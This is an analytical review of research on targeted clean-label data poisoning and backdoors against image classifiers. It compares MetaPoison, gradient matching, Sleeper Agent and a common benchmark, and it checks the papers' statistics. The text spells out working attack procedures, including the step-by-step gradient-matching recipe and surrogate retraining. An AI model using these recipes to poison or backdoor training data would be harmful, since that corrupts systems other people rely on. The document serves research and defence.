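The average loss on the surrogates fell from about 9 to about 4 in the first 25 rounds and then levelled off. It never went below zero, so on average the surrogates still did not classify the airplane as a frog after the two look-ahead steps. But the success rate on fully trained victims kept rising up to round 200.

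The researchers explain the first part by noting that two steps are a tiny piece of training. A poison that nudges the weights slightly in two steps can nudge them again in every later epoch, and the effects add up. This does not explain why poisons keep improving after the measured nudge has stopped growing. Later rounds, with their new random starts, may make the poisons less dependent on particular networks without lowering the average loss, but the experiment does not test this. The researchers chose 60 rounds as a compromise with computing time, and the attack was still improving at that point.

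### Number, seeds and stages

To support their design, Huang and colleagues varied the number of surrogate models in the ensemble. Poisons designed on a single surrogate were ineffective. Success tended to rise as surrogates were added, and levelled off at around 24.

This is the main evidence that an attacker needs many surrogates, and it has the shape the variance calculation would predict. But changing the size of the ensemble changes the number of training stages behind each update, the number of random starts, and the amount of computation. If the program ran as written, a lone surrogate would start at epoch 24, restart three times in 60 rounds, and provide one stage of training for each update. An ensemble of 24 provides 24 stages at a time and about 80 random starts in total. It also takes 24 times as much computation per round, so the comparison does not show what one surrogate could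 do with the same computation.

The re-initialisation test comes closer to isolating the effect of the random seeds. The researchers again used 24 surrogates, but each restarted from its original initial weights instead of drawing new ones. The success rate was 51%, against 60% with new weights, across 100 victim runs. They call the improvement "modest but significant". However, if each rate rests on 100 independent victims, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 9 could easily be due to chance. Even if the gap is real, the result suggests that 24 random starts provide most of the benefit of 80.

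| Comparison | Surrogates at once | Random starts over 60 rounds | Stages in each update | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of ensemble | 1 or 24 | 4 or about 80 | 1 or 24 | ineffective with 1, near its peak with 24 |
| Initial weights kept or renewed | 24 | 24 or about 80 | 24 in both | 51% kept, 60% renewed |

Neither comparison isolates the effect of training stage. A direct test would compare 24 staggered surrogates with 24 that have different seeds but are all at the same epoch. The unstaggered group could train and restart together, so that over the whole attack it passed through the same stages as the staggered group but never mixed them in one update. Another test would use 24 checkpoints, or saved copies, from different epochs of a single run, varying the stage while keeping the seed fixed. The published ablations include neither test. The evidence for staggering is the researchers'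 observation that poisons developed alongside a network come to fit its last epochs, but they give no success rates for this.

They also varied the number of look-ahead steps. One step was too few for high success rates, two to nine worked about equally well, and twelve was slightly better. They chose two to save computing time. These results are for their full method, with the ensemble and restarts, and might not carry over to a single surrogate.

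### What the reviewers doubted

The paper's five NeurIPS 2020 reviewers raised some of the same problems. One asked whether the method of Huang and colleagues did better because of its approach to the two-level problem or just because it used an ensemble, and wanted a deeper explanation of why the method's parts made such a difference. The reviewer suggested comparing it with Convex Polytope, which also uses many surrogates. The published from-scratch comparison is with feature collision, which never succeeded, but the paper does not report giving feature collision the same 24 staggered surrogates. This leaves open whether a simpler objective would have worked with that ensemble.

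Another reviewer pointed out that the adversarial loss, the look-ahead and the image perturbation method all came from earlier work. The reviewer considered the two new elements, the ensemble and the re-initialisation, minor. If so, the case for the paper depends heavily on the ablations of those two elements.

In their reply to the reviews, Huang and colleagues said their attack differs from that of Muñoz-González and colleagues because the older attack differentiates through the whole of training. A reviewer said this was untrue, because the older attack also stops after a reduced number of steps. If the reviewer is right, the many random starts distinguish the new method more than the shortened look-ahead does.

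The same reviewer suggested why the shortcut might even be an advantage. Poisons that solve the full problem exactly for one network may fit that network too closely, while a rough solution averaged over random networks could generalise better. Huang and colleagues did not compare the two approaches directly on deep networks.

One reviewer also asked whether the attacker has to train the surrogates separately or could train one network and save it at different epochs, and whether the six hours included training them. The algorithm calls for separate random starts, but saving copies of a single run would take much less compute. Another reviewer objected that the attack assumes knowledge of the entire training set. This matters for the claim that the victim is unknown, because in the main experiments the attacker knows almost everything about the victim except the seed.

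The reviewers' scores were borderline, and the conference asked for emergency reviews. According to the discussion summary, all the reviewers acknowledged that Huang and colleagues had developed an important practical method. The reviewer who had asked about the source of the advantage still thought, after reading the reply, that its impact was "more practical than fundamental".

### Differentiating through all of training

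Looking only two steps ahead was a response to the limits of 2020, which have since eased. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) compute exact gradients, called metagradients, through an entire training run, for models with billions of weights and for thousands of training steps.

The method saves memory by rerunning parts of training. To differentiate through training, a program has to go backwards from the last step to the first, and at each step it needs the weights from that point. Suppose a run has eight steps and the program saves only the starting weights and the weights after step 4. To go back through steps 8 to 5, it retrains from the weights saved after step 4 to recover the missing ones. It then deletes the recovered weights and does the same for steps 4 to 1, retraining from the starting weights. This works only if training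 is repeatable, so the program fixes the data order and all other random choices while it computes one gradient.

Engstrom and colleagues apply the idea repeatedly, dividing each segment into $k$ shorter ones. For a run of $T$ steps, the program stores about $k\log_k T$ sets of weights and trains about $1+\log_k T$ times. With $k=2$ and 2,048 steps, it stores 22 sets instead of 2,048 but trains about 12 times.

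Huang and colleagues were right about the other obstacle. With standard training procedures, the exact gradients were often infinite and generally useless for optimisation. A tiny change to the data could alter training so abruptly that the gradient at one point didn't predict the effect of nearby changes. To find a smoother procedure, Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on the original data, on slightly altered data and on data altered twice as much, and checked whether each weight moved in the same direction both times. They made training smoother by widening the network, moving its normalisation layers and scaling down its final output, among other changes, which slightly reduced accuracy.

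They then used metagradients to lower a network's overall accuracy. They split CIFAR-10's 60,000 images into 40,000 for training, 10,000 for designing the attack and 10,000 for testing, and altered 1,000 (2.5%) of the training images. Accuracy on the test images fell from 92% to 78%. Under the same conditions, the strongest earlier attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

That result isn't comparable with *MetaPoison*'s success rates. Engstrom and colleagues did not aim at a chosen target, and they regard their goal as harder. But they allowed any valid pixel values and optimised the labels as well as the images, so their poisons are not clean-label and a person might well notice them.

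The researchers did test the poisons on new seeds. At each step of the attack, they trained a new network from random weights on newly shuffled data that included the current poisons, and measured its accuracy before using it to improve the poisons. Each measurement therefore came from a network that had not been used to design the poisons it trained on. They also trained a standard network, without the changes that made training smooth, on data containing the finished poisons. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, so roughly 70% of the damage carried over to it.

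This attack uses one surrogate at a time, with no staggering. Its gradient runs through the whole of training, so it accounts for every stage without a separate network for each. This suggests that *MetaPoison* may need a staggered ensemble partly because its gradient covers only two training steps. Engstrom and colleagues' attack still draws a new seed for each update to the poison, so it averages over seeds in succession instead of all at once. They did not test reusing one seed throughout, so their result is evidence against needing several surrogates in each update, but not against needing several seeds.

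## The case for a single surrogate

Engstrom and colleagues needed only one surrogate at a time because they computed how each poison would affect the finished weights. Geiping and colleagues had argued in 2020 that one surrogate could be enough even without that computation. Their attack, gradient matching, is designed to make each training step on the poisons move the weights in the direction the attacker wants, rather than to predict where training will end. It usually uses a single network fully trained on clean data.

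### Imitating a mislabelled image

An attacker who could add any image with any label would add the target with the wrong label. Deep networks can fit almost any training data, so the victim would learn that label along with the others. A clean-label attacker cannot do this. But an image affects training only through its gradient, which determines how the weights change at each step. If the poisons together produced the same gradient as the mislabelled target, they would change the weights in the same way.

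Let $g_t$ be the gradient that the mislabelled target would produce, and $g_p$ the sum of the gradients that the $P$ poisons produce with their correct labels:

$$g_t(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_t,\theta),y_{\text{adv}}\big),\qquad g_p(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big).$$

Ideally, $g_p/P$ would equal $g_t$ at all the weights the victim passes through. Geiping and colleagues consider this infeasible because the size of gradients varies dramatically during training. They match only the direction, and minimise

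$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\langle g_t(\theta),\,g_p(\theta)\rangle}{\lVert g_t(\theta)\rVert\,\lVert g_p(\theta)\rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. On ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, the attack succeeded in 91.25% of trials when it matched only the gradients' direction, using the cosine, and in 61.25% when it matched their size as well. Matching both worked better on very narrow versions of the network.

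The gradients cover the weights of every layer, whereas the feature-based attacks usually work on a single layer. To test how much this matters, the researchers changed only the objective in their method, replacing it with that of feature collision or Bullseye Polytope. Each attack had one surrogate, a budget of 1% and a perturbation bound of 16. Against ResNet-18 trained from scratch, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials, Bullseye Polytope in 3.75% and feature collision in 1.25%. On a shallower six-layer network, with a bound of 32, the rates were 86.25%, 78.75% and 52.5% respectively. The ResNet-18 result is therefore strong evidence that a better objective can make a single surrogate useful.

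### The steps of the attack

1. Take a network trained on clean data and keep its weights fixed.
2. Choose $P$ training images that already have the label the attacker wants for the target, and add a random perturbation within ε to each.
3. Shift, crop and possibly mirror each poison at random.
4. Compute $g_t$, $g_p$ and the loss $\mathcal{B}$.
5. Change the poisons' pixels in the direction that lowers $\mathcal{B}$, and clip any change larger than ε.
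6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until they have run 250 times.
7. Start again from new random perturbations, eight times in all, and keep the poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

Step 5 differentiates the gradient $g_p$ to find how it would shift if a pixel changed. The calculation uses only the target and the poisons, so the attacker needs a trained network but not the rest of the training set. The surrogate never changes, unlike the surrogates in *MetaPoison*. Success fell to 40% when the researchers stopped after 50 repetitions instead of 250.

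### How one surrogate could mislead

Suppose a network has only two weights. On surrogate A, the target's gradient is $(3,4)$ and the poisons' gradient is $(4,3)$. Both have length 5, so their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{3\times4+4\times3}{5\times5}=\frac{24}{25}=0.96.$$

A small training step of size $\alpha$ on the poisons lowers the adversarial loss by about $24\alpha$, almost as much as the same step on the mislabelled target itself would (about $25\alpha$).

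On surrogate B, which has a different seed, the target's gradient is again $(3,4)$, but the same poisons produce $(4,-3)$. The cosine similarity is now

$$\frac{3\times4+4\times(-3)}{5\times5}=0.$$

Training on the poisons moves B at right angles to the direction the attacker wants, so B's adversarial loss hardly changes. An attacker who has only A measures a loss $\mathcal{B}$ of 0.04 and concludes that the poisons are nearly perfect. An attacker who averages $\mathcal{B}$ over both networks measures 0.52 and keeps looking for poisons that also work on B.

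Gradient matching on one surrogate therefore works only if victims tend to resemble A, which the formula does not guarantee. The victim also passes through many sets of weights during training, and the poisons must stay aligned at most of them.

### The descent proposition

Geiping and colleagues adapt a classical theorem on optimisation to show when alignment would be enough. Suppose the adversarial loss cannot fall below some limit, and let $C$ bound how fast its gradient can change as the weights move. If the victim takes a step of size $\alpha_k$ down the gradient of its training loss, then

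$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_{k+1})\le\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_k)-\alpha_k\langle\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}},\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\rangle+C\alpha_k^2\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\rVert^2 .$$

The middle term is the reduction that comes from alignment, and the last term allows for the step going too far. With $\gamma_k$ as the angle between the two gradients, the adversarial loss is sure to fall if

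$$\alpha_k C<\cos\gamma_k\,\frac{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\rVert}{\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\rVert}.$$

The paper's proposition has this last ratio upside down, but its proof gives the form above. The proposition concludes that the gradient of the adversarial loss shrinks to zero if the cosine also stays above some fixed positive number from some step onwards. The victim would then reach a point where the adversarial loss has levelled off, even though the victim trained only on its own data. The proposition omits another condition needed for this conclusion, that the steps do not shrink too quickly. Otherwise the victim could stop moving before reaching that point.

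Even then, the adversarial loss might level off at a value too high for the victim to misclassify the target. Moreover, the proposition requires the target's gradient to align with the gradient of the whole training set, but the attack aligns it only with the poisons' gradient, and the poisons make up 1% of the images or less.

Geiping and colleagues identify continuous alignment as their strongest assumption, because they optimise alignment at one set of weights and the victim passes through thousands of others. They defend it by considering an attacker with no perturbation bound, whose best poison would be a copy of the target carrying the attacker's label. The copy's gradient would match the target's at any weights. A poison that may change each pixel by only 16 is far from a copy, so this argument suggests that alignment carries over better as the bound grows, but whether it carries over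 well enough at a particular bound has to be measured.

### Alignment during a victim's training

The researchers trained one ResNet-18 on poisoned data and another on clean data. For every batch, they measured the cosine similarity between the batch's gradient and the gradient of the mislabelled target, then averaged the results over each epoch. Early in training, the average was positive in both networks. It stayed positive in the poisoned network but turned negative in the clean one, which means ordinary training was pushing the target away from the attacker's label.

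*Analysis of Data Security Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning*, a thesis by co-author Fowl (2022), describes this slightly more cautiously, as positive alignment "after a small number of epochs". It also shows that the effect is small. From epoch 14 onwards, the curves for both networks fit on a scale from −0.03 to 0.01, and a cosine of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of 89.4 degrees, almost a right angle. Geiping and colleagues argue that the sign matters more than the size, since many of the batches in the average contain one poison or none. Small effects in the right direction can add up over thousands of steps, as also seems to happen with the poisons in *MetaPoison*.

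These measurements support the assumption, but they come from one poisoned victim with the same architecture as the surrogate. They also do not show that the step size stays within the proposition's limit, which is strict when alignment is this low. With gradients of equal length and a cosine of 0.01, the limit is about a hundred times smaller than with perfect alignment. The proposition is therefore better read as an explanation of how the attack can work than as a guarantee.

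The curves also suggest why the attacker might not need surrogates from every stage of training. In the first epochs, even the clean network's gradient pointed slightly towards the attacker's label, so the poisons were mainly needed later, when the victim more closely resembled a finished surrogate. A test that varied how long the surrogate trained is consistent with this. Training for only 20 epochs could be enough with a bound of 16, while success kept improving with longer training when the bound was 8. A well-trained network was the best single choice here, although Huang and colleagues had wanted poisons that work at every stage. The researchers did not test whether a mixture of stages would have been better.

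### Augmentation and restarts instead of more surrogates

Most developers augment their images, so a victim rarely trains on a poison exactly as the attacker made it. The network might receive the image shifted by three pixels and mirrored, and a finely tuned pattern of pixel changes may then produce a quite different gradient.

Differentiable augmentation addresses this in step 3 of the attack. In each repetition, the program applies a new random shift, crop or flip to the poison and computes the gradient of the transformed version. If a shift does not line up with the pixel grid, each new pixel is a weighted average of neighbouring original pixels, so the program can work backwards through the transformation to find how to change the originals. Over 250 repetitions, the poisons have to work under many transformations, much as an ensemble makes them work on many networks, but the attacker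 trains no additional surrogates.

Geiping and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1% and a bound of 16. They randomly chose ten targets and a poison class for each, and trained eight new victims per target. The ranges below are standard errors across the ten targets.

| Surrogates | Attack uses augmentation | Victim uses augmentation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 100% |
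| 1 | no | yes | 32.5% ± 12.3 |
| 8 | no | printed as no, probably yes | 78.75% ± 11.8 |
| 1 | yes | yes | 91.25% ± 6.1 |

The third row seems to contain a mistake. As printed, it describes victims that did not augment their images, which would mean that eight surrogates did worse than the single surrogate in the first row. But the caption says that differentiable augmentation can replace an ensemble of eight, and that comparison makes sense only if the victims in the third and fourth rows trained in the same way. Another copy of the paper has the same two crosses in that row, so the mistake is probably in the original table.

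If those victims did augment, going from one surrogate to eight raised success from 32.5% to 78.75%, while adding augmentation to the single surrogate instead raised it to 91.25%. The difference between 78.75% and 91.25% is about the size of its standard error, so augmentation did at least roughly as well as the ensemble but may not have done better. The experiment supports replacing the ensemble with a single augmented surrogate because that requires less computation, although the ensemble also produced a large gain.

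The other substitute is restarting from new random perturbations, as in step 7. The optimisation can get stuck with poorly aligned poisons depending on where it starts, so the attacker makes eight attempts and keeps the poisons with the best alignment on the surrogate. Huang and colleagues had found that the loss on their surrogates stopped falling long before the poisons stopped improving. But restarts did raise success in gradient matching, so its loss on the surrogate seems at least somewhat useful for choosing between sets of poisons.

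The researchers also combined one, two, four or eight surrogates with one or eight starts. The success scale in Fowl's version of the plot runs only from 86% to 100%, so even the weakest combination succeeded in most trials. More starts helped with a single surrogate as well as with an ensemble. But with so little room for improvement, this was an easy setting in which to show that one surrogate is enough.

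The common benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues is a harder test because it halves the perturbation bound to 8. Poisons made on one ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of 100 trials on new ResNet-18 victims, compared with 55% for poisons made on four. The gap of 10 percentage points has a standard error of about 7, so this comparison alone cannot rule out chance, but it fits the researchers' description of the benefit as "modest, but stable". Geiping and colleagues still listed "restarts and small model ensembles" among their practical measures when they presented the work at ICLR 2021. They also used an ensemble of mixed architectures when the victim's architecture could differ from the surrogate's.

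### The comparison with *MetaPoison*

On ResNet-18, with a budget of 1% and a bound of 16, gradient matching with one surrogate succeeded in 90% of trials, while *MetaPoison* with 24 surrogates succeeded in 42.5%. On the six-layer network, gradient matching succeeded in 86.25% of trials with a bound of 32, and *MetaPoison* succeeded in 35% with a bound of 16. *MetaPoison* did worse on this network with a bound of 32.

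These results show that an attacker does not need 24 surrogates to poison a network trained from scratch. They do not show whether the better objective made the difference, because the attacks differed in several other ways:

- Gradient matching used differentiable augmentation. Huang and colleagues left augmentation off by default, and Geiping and colleagues do not report turning it on for their comparison.
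- Gradient matching kept the best of eight restarts.
- Huang and colleagues had chosen their settings for a bound of 8 combined with a slight change of colours. Geiping and colleagues suggest that these settings may explain why *MetaPoison* did worse at 32.

Augmentation could account for much of the gap. The victims in the comparison augmented their images. Against such victims, gradient matching with one surrogate and no augmentation of its own succeeded in 32.5% of trials. *MetaPoison* succeeded in 42.5%, but the difference is within the margin of error.

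The disputed third row of the table provides some evidence in favour of the objective. If the victims in that row did augment their data, then gradient matching with eight surrogates and no differentiable augmentation succeeded in 78.75% of trials, well above *MetaPoison*'s rate with three times as many surrogates. Two experiments that the paper does not report would separate the explanations more cleanly. One would run *MetaPoison* with differentiable augmentation and a single surrogate, and the other would run gradient matching on 24 staggered surrogates.

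### Counting the cost

Geiping and colleagues estimate that *MetaPoison* takes as much computation as 8,893 epochs of ordinary training. For each surrogate in each round, they count two look-ahead steps and one step of clean training, each of them roughly as expensive as an epoch, and double the total because the program has to differentiate through the look-ahead. Over 60 rounds and 24 surrogates this gives

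$$3\times2\times60\times24=8{,}640 .$$

They then add 253 epochs for staggering the surrogates. The paper writes this as the sum of the numbers from 0 to 23, but that sum is 276. Fowl keeps the figure of 253 and ends the sum at 22. Neither figure matches the 300 epochs that staggering took in the experiments of Huang and colleagues. The correction changes the overall figure by less than 1%.

The doubling matters more. The epoch of clean training involves no look-ahead, so it should not be counted twice. Counting it once gives $(2\times2+1)\times60\times24=7{,}200$ epochs, or 7,500 with the staggering. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues, who counted 5,760 passes for the look-ahead and left out surrogate training.

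By a similar rough count, gradient matching on CIFAR-10 processes 500 poisons 250 times for each of eight starts, which comes to a million images, or 20 epochs. Differentiating the gradient might double this to 40 epochs, and training the surrogate takes another 40. The total of about 80 epochs is around 1% of *MetaPoison*'s, so the claim that gradient matching takes far less compute holds despite the errors in the published arithmetic.

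### ImageNet from scratch

Gradient matching needs less computation, which made it possible to attack ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Geiping and colleagues estimated that *MetaPoison* would need over 500 days on one graphics processor to make poisons for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Gradient matching took less than four hours. The researchers downloaded a network already trained on ImageNet instead of training their own surrogate.

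With a budget of 0.05% and a bound of 8, the poisons succeeded against 80% of ResNet-18 victims trained from scratch. This was the first successful targeted attack on networks trained from scratch on the full dataset. But the researchers trained only one victim for each of ten targets, so the rate is eight out of ten, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97%.

The budget is also larger than it sounds. All the poisons come from the class that the attacker wants the target to join, and an average ImageNet class contains 0.1% of the images. A budget of 0.05% is therefore about half of a typical class, while a 1% budget on CIFAR-10 is a tenth of a class.

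The downloaded surrogate had learned from the same photographs as the victims, so the researchers also trained a surrogate on a random half of ImageNet and a victim on another random half, which left out about half of the poisons. Four of five attacks still succeeded. When each network had 30% of the images, three of five did. Five trials are too few to measure how much success declines, but a single surrogate evidently does not need to share all its training data with the victim.

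The ImageNet experiments used a single surrogate because an ensemble would have taken too much compute. They show that one surrogate can work at that scale, but not how much an attacker would lose by using only one.

### Retraining the surrogate

The victim trains on the poisons from the start, but a fixed surrogate has trained only on clean data. Poisons made on that surrogate may therefore fail in the way Shafahi and colleagues saw with feature collision, where training on the poison corrected the flaw it exploited.

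In *Sleeper Agent* (2022), Souri, Fowl and colleagues addressed this by retraining the surrogate while they designed the poisons. Their attack is a backdoor, so it has to make the victim misclassify many images instead of one target. The attacker wants the victim to label any image of a source class, such as dogs, as another class, such as cats, whenever the image carries a small colourful patch. The poisons are altered cat photographs that keep their correct label and do not contain the patch.

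Gradient matching does not extend easily to many images at once. When Geiping and colleagues kept the budget at 1% and increased the number of targets from one to two and then four, the success rate per target fell from 90% to 65% and 36.25%. Souri and colleagues replace the gradient of a single target with the average gradient of several source-class images with the patch added. They make two further changes:

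- They choose as poisons the images whose own gradients are largest, since these have the most influence on training.
- They pause the design of the poisons at regular intervals, retrain the surrogate on data that includes the current poisons, and continue with its new weights.

Over 250 optimisation steps, the surrogate is retrained four times, after steps 50, 100, 150 and 200. The first 50 steps produce poisons that work on a clean network. The next 50 adjust them to work on a network already trained on those poisons, and so on.

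With a budget of 1%, a bound of 16, and victims that had the surrogate's architecture but new random weights, success rates on CIFAR-10 were 85% for ResNet-18, 73% for MobileNetV2 and 75% for VGG11. These rates measure the share of patched source-class images that receive the attacker's label, so they are not directly comparable with rates for a single target. On ResNet-18, success fell to 25% when the budget was reduced to 0.1%, and to 37% when the bound was reduced to 8 with the budget still at 1%. Success also ranged from almost every patched image to very few, depending on the pair of classes.

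Retraining accounts for a good part of the result. Without it, success on ResNet-18 was 63%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.05%, retraining twice raised success from 22% to 44%.

This seems to conflict with the results of Huang and colleagues, whose *MetaPoison* attack worked better when the surrogates trained on clean data. The reason may be that *MetaPoison*'s look-ahead steps already take some account of how a network responds to the poisons, whereas plain gradient matching needs retraining to do this.

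Souri and colleagues also varied the number of surrogates with and without retraining, which makes theirs the most direct comparison between using more networks and updating one:

| ResNet-18 surrogates | No retraining | Retrained four times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% ± 6.1 | 85.3% ± 5.9 |
| 2 | 64.7% ± 5.7 | 87.4% ± 6.2 |
| 4 | 74.8% ± 4.1 | 88.5% ± 6.0 |

Going from one surrogate to four added about 11 percentage points without retraining but only 3 with it, and the 3-point gain is far smaller than the standard errors. Retraining a single surrogate four times takes five training runs, one more than training four fixed surrogates. However, each of the 250 optimisation steps uses one network instead of four. The single retrained surrogate reached 85%, against 75% for the four fixed ones, though that gap too could be due to chance.

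## The case that reported success rates mislead

Both sides of the dispute over using one surrogate or many cite success rates, but several of the gaps so far were small enough to be due to chance. Sceptics argue more broadly that a success rate depends on the test as much as on the attack, and that an average over a few targets hides how much an attack's success varies from target to target.

### A common benchmark

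Schwarzschild and colleagues designed their benchmark so that attacks with the same goal would face the same test. For training from scratch on CIFAR-10, the rules are as follows:

- The attacker may alter 500 of the 50,000 training images, with a perturbation bound of 8.
- A fixed random draw picks the target, the poisons' class and the images to alter, so every attack faces the same 100 cases.
- The attacker receives the weights of one trained ResNet-18.
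- The testers train a ResNet-18, a MobileNetV2 and a VGG11 from random weights on each set of poisons, for 200 epochs with random crops and flips, and average the three success rates.

On the benchmark's web page, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues also require anyone who wants to be ranked to publish all 100 sets of poisons, so that others can check the result without making new ones.

The researchers re-created the original set-ups of four attacks. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials, Convex Polytope in 88%, the clean-label backdoor in 86% and the hidden-trigger backdoor in 69%. In the from-scratch benchmark, all four scored below 3%, with 1% for the clean-label backdoor and 2.67% for the hidden-trigger backdoor. Neither backdoor succeeded once in 25 trials on TinyImageNet. Gradient matching was the only attack to do much better on CIFAR-10, at 26%.

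The papers that introduced feature collision and Convex Polytope never tested training from scratch, so the attacks' low scores do not contradict them. The clean-label backdoor is stronger evidence that reported success rates mislead, because its original set-up did train the victim from scratch and its success rate still fell from 86% to 1%.

### Which settings lowered the scores

To find out what the attacks depended on, Schwarzschild and colleagues changed one part of each original set-up at a time and ran about 100 trials for each change.

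| Change to the original set-up | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| Augmentation, rescaled pixel values and SGD | 51% | 12% | 1% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (no change) | 80% |
| Perturbation bound of 8 | 7% | 80% | 10% |
| Network pretrained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% |
| Victim's architecture differs from the surrogate's | 4% | 16% | 86% (no change) |
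| Target image mirrored | 7% | 40% | not tested |

The original tests of feature collision and Convex Polytope used Adam to turn gradients into weight updates, instead of the usual rule, stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

Either of two ordinary choices was enough to make the clean-label backdoor fail most of the time. Halving its original bound of 16 cut success to 10%, and augmentation, with the changes that came with it, cut success to 1%. The benchmark imposes both the smaller bound and augmentation. It also allows a larger trigger patch, which helped the attack when the researchers tested it separately.

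The other two attacks are harder to diagnose. They failed when the victim was trained from scratch, which is not among the changes in the table. The most likely reason is that training moves the victim's features away from where the surrogate's were, as Shafahi and colleagues found when they retrained every layer.

Some of the paper's explanations are weaker than its overall case. Schwarzschild and colleagues write that models trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison. With augmentation in both cases, switching from Adam to SGD reduced Convex Polytope's success rate from 37% to 12% (the paper's text gives 19%) but raised feature collision's from 42% to 51%. The researchers also criticise earlier papers for testing only one pair of classes, but the original pairs turned out to be slightly harder than random ones. Feature collision succeeded in 80% of trials on its original pair,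 and Convex Polytope in 83%.

Their evidence on dataset size is stronger. They kept the budget at 1% and increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000. Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while feature collision's rose from 46% to 78% and the clean-label backdoor's from 6% to 92%. Convex Polytope therefore ranks first of the three with 500 images and last with 50,000, which is why the researchers regard a percentage budget alone as a poor basis for comparing attacks.

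They also doubt that attackers could usually alter so many images. When they searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names, the most common source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. A 1% budget on CIFAR-10 is a tenth of one class, which falls within that range, but the benchmark's budget for TinyImageNet is half of a class.

The benchmark can also understate what an attacker could do, because the older attacks' scores come from a single surrogate. In a separate fine-tuning test with 250 poisons among 2,500 images, Schwarzschild and colleagues made poisons using several architectures at once. Against victims with architectures unknown to the attacker, feature collision's success rose from 17% to 69% and Convex Polytope's from 5% to 37%. Feature collision's success against the known network fell from 93% to 79%.

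Even results from a standard test need checking. For feature collision on TinyImageNet with an unfamiliar architecture, the paper reports a fine-tuning success rate of 2%, but Schwarzschild and colleagues give 32% on the web page.

### Easy and hard targets

Even a benchmark with fixed rules reports an average success rate. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how success varies around that average. They used gradient matching to attack each of the first 100 airplane images in the CIFAR-10 test set nine times, once for every wrong label. They used a poisoning budget of 1% and trained eight victim models per attack.

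The 900 attacks had an average success rate of 78.94%, but 58.67% of them succeeded on all eight victims and 17.44% succeeded on three or fewer. If every attack had had the same 78.94% chance on every victim, only about 15% would have succeeded on all eight and about 1% on three or fewer. Most of the variation must therefore come from the target, the chosen label or the particular poisons, rather than from the victims' seeds.

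Xu and colleagues call their attacker white-box because it knows the architecture, the clean training data and the training procedure. They chose this setting because, they say, attacks through surrogates "suffer a severe performance drop", for which they cite the common benchmark. But each victim starts from new random weights that the attacker does not know, so the setting is close to what Geiping and colleagues call grey-box. The results therefore apply to transfer between seeds, and do not show how many more targets would become hard if the victim also had a different architecture.

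### Predicting which targets are hard

Xu and colleagues suspected that a target is hard to poison if clean networks classify it correctly throughout training. They measure this with ergodic prediction accuracy, or EPA. Suppose a researcher trains $M$ networks on clean data from different seeds, for $N$ epochs each. Let $c_{mn}$ be 1 if network $m$ labels the target correctly after epoch $n$, and 0 if it does not. EPA is the average of these values:

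$$\text{EPA}=\frac{c_{11}+c_{12}+\dots+c_{MN}}{MN}.$$

The CIFAR-10 experiment used 100 networks and 40 epochs, giving 4,000 predictions per image. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time on a car with an EPA of 0.9988, or about five wrong predictions out of 4,000. They succeeded 90% of the time on a car with an EPA of 0.6775, and 99% on one with an EPA of 0.0275.

For each of the ten classes, the researchers then attacked the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest, which required 72,000 victim models. For airplanes, the attack success rate was 47.28% on the high-EPA images and 93.83% on the low-EPA ones.

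Mistakes that clean networks already make cannot explain the gap. Clean networks often misclassify low-EPA images, so some of these attacks may have succeeded without the poisons. Xu and colleagues found 1,135 such combinations of image and label among 9,000, and they describe removing them only from a later analysis. But a clean network gives each image one label, so at most one of the nine attacks on an image could succeed without the poisons on a given seed. Even if one always did, the other eight would still have succeeded about 93% of the time.

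EPA is less useful away from these extremes. Among 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with gradient matching's success was only −0.144, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation. For Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.511. The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, where in one test gradient matching succeeded on 66% of victims for high-EPA targets but only 25% for low-EPA targets. The researchers attribute this to underfitting, since each class has just 500 training images.

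Success also depends on the budget. With a budget of 1%, attacks on dogs nearly always succeeded, at rates of 96% for high-EPA images and 99% for low-EPA ones. With a budget of 0.1%, the rates were 26% and 66%. But more poisons did not always overcome a hard target. In another test, raising the budget from 1% to 5% increased the success rate on ten high-EPA images only from 64% to 73%, while ten low-EPA images had a success rate of 70% with a budget of 0.1%.

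EPA gives one number per image, although some wrong labels are easier to induce than others. Xu and colleagues therefore add two measures that depend on the label. Poisoning distance, $\delta$, starts from a clean network with weights $\theta_c$ and asks how large a single training step on the mislabelled target would have to be to change the network's answer:

$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\ f(x_t;\,\theta_c-\eta\,g_t)=y_{\text{adv}}\}.$$

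Here $f(x_t;\theta)$ is the label that a network with weights $\theta$ gives the target, and $g_t$ is the gradient that gradient matching is meant to imitate, taken at $\theta_c$. Suppose the correct label leads the attacker's label by 6 points in the network's scores, and a step of size $\eta$ narrows the lead by $50\eta$. Then $\delta$ is 6/50, or 0.12, which is about the size of the distances the researchers measured. They averaged $\delta$ over eight clean networks.

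The second measure, the budget lower bound $\tau$, concerns the weights $\theta_p=\theta_c-\delta g_t$ at the end of that step. For training to settle at $\theta_p$, the poisons' gradients must cancel the gradient of the clean data. One poison can contribute only so much, so a minimum number of poisons follows:

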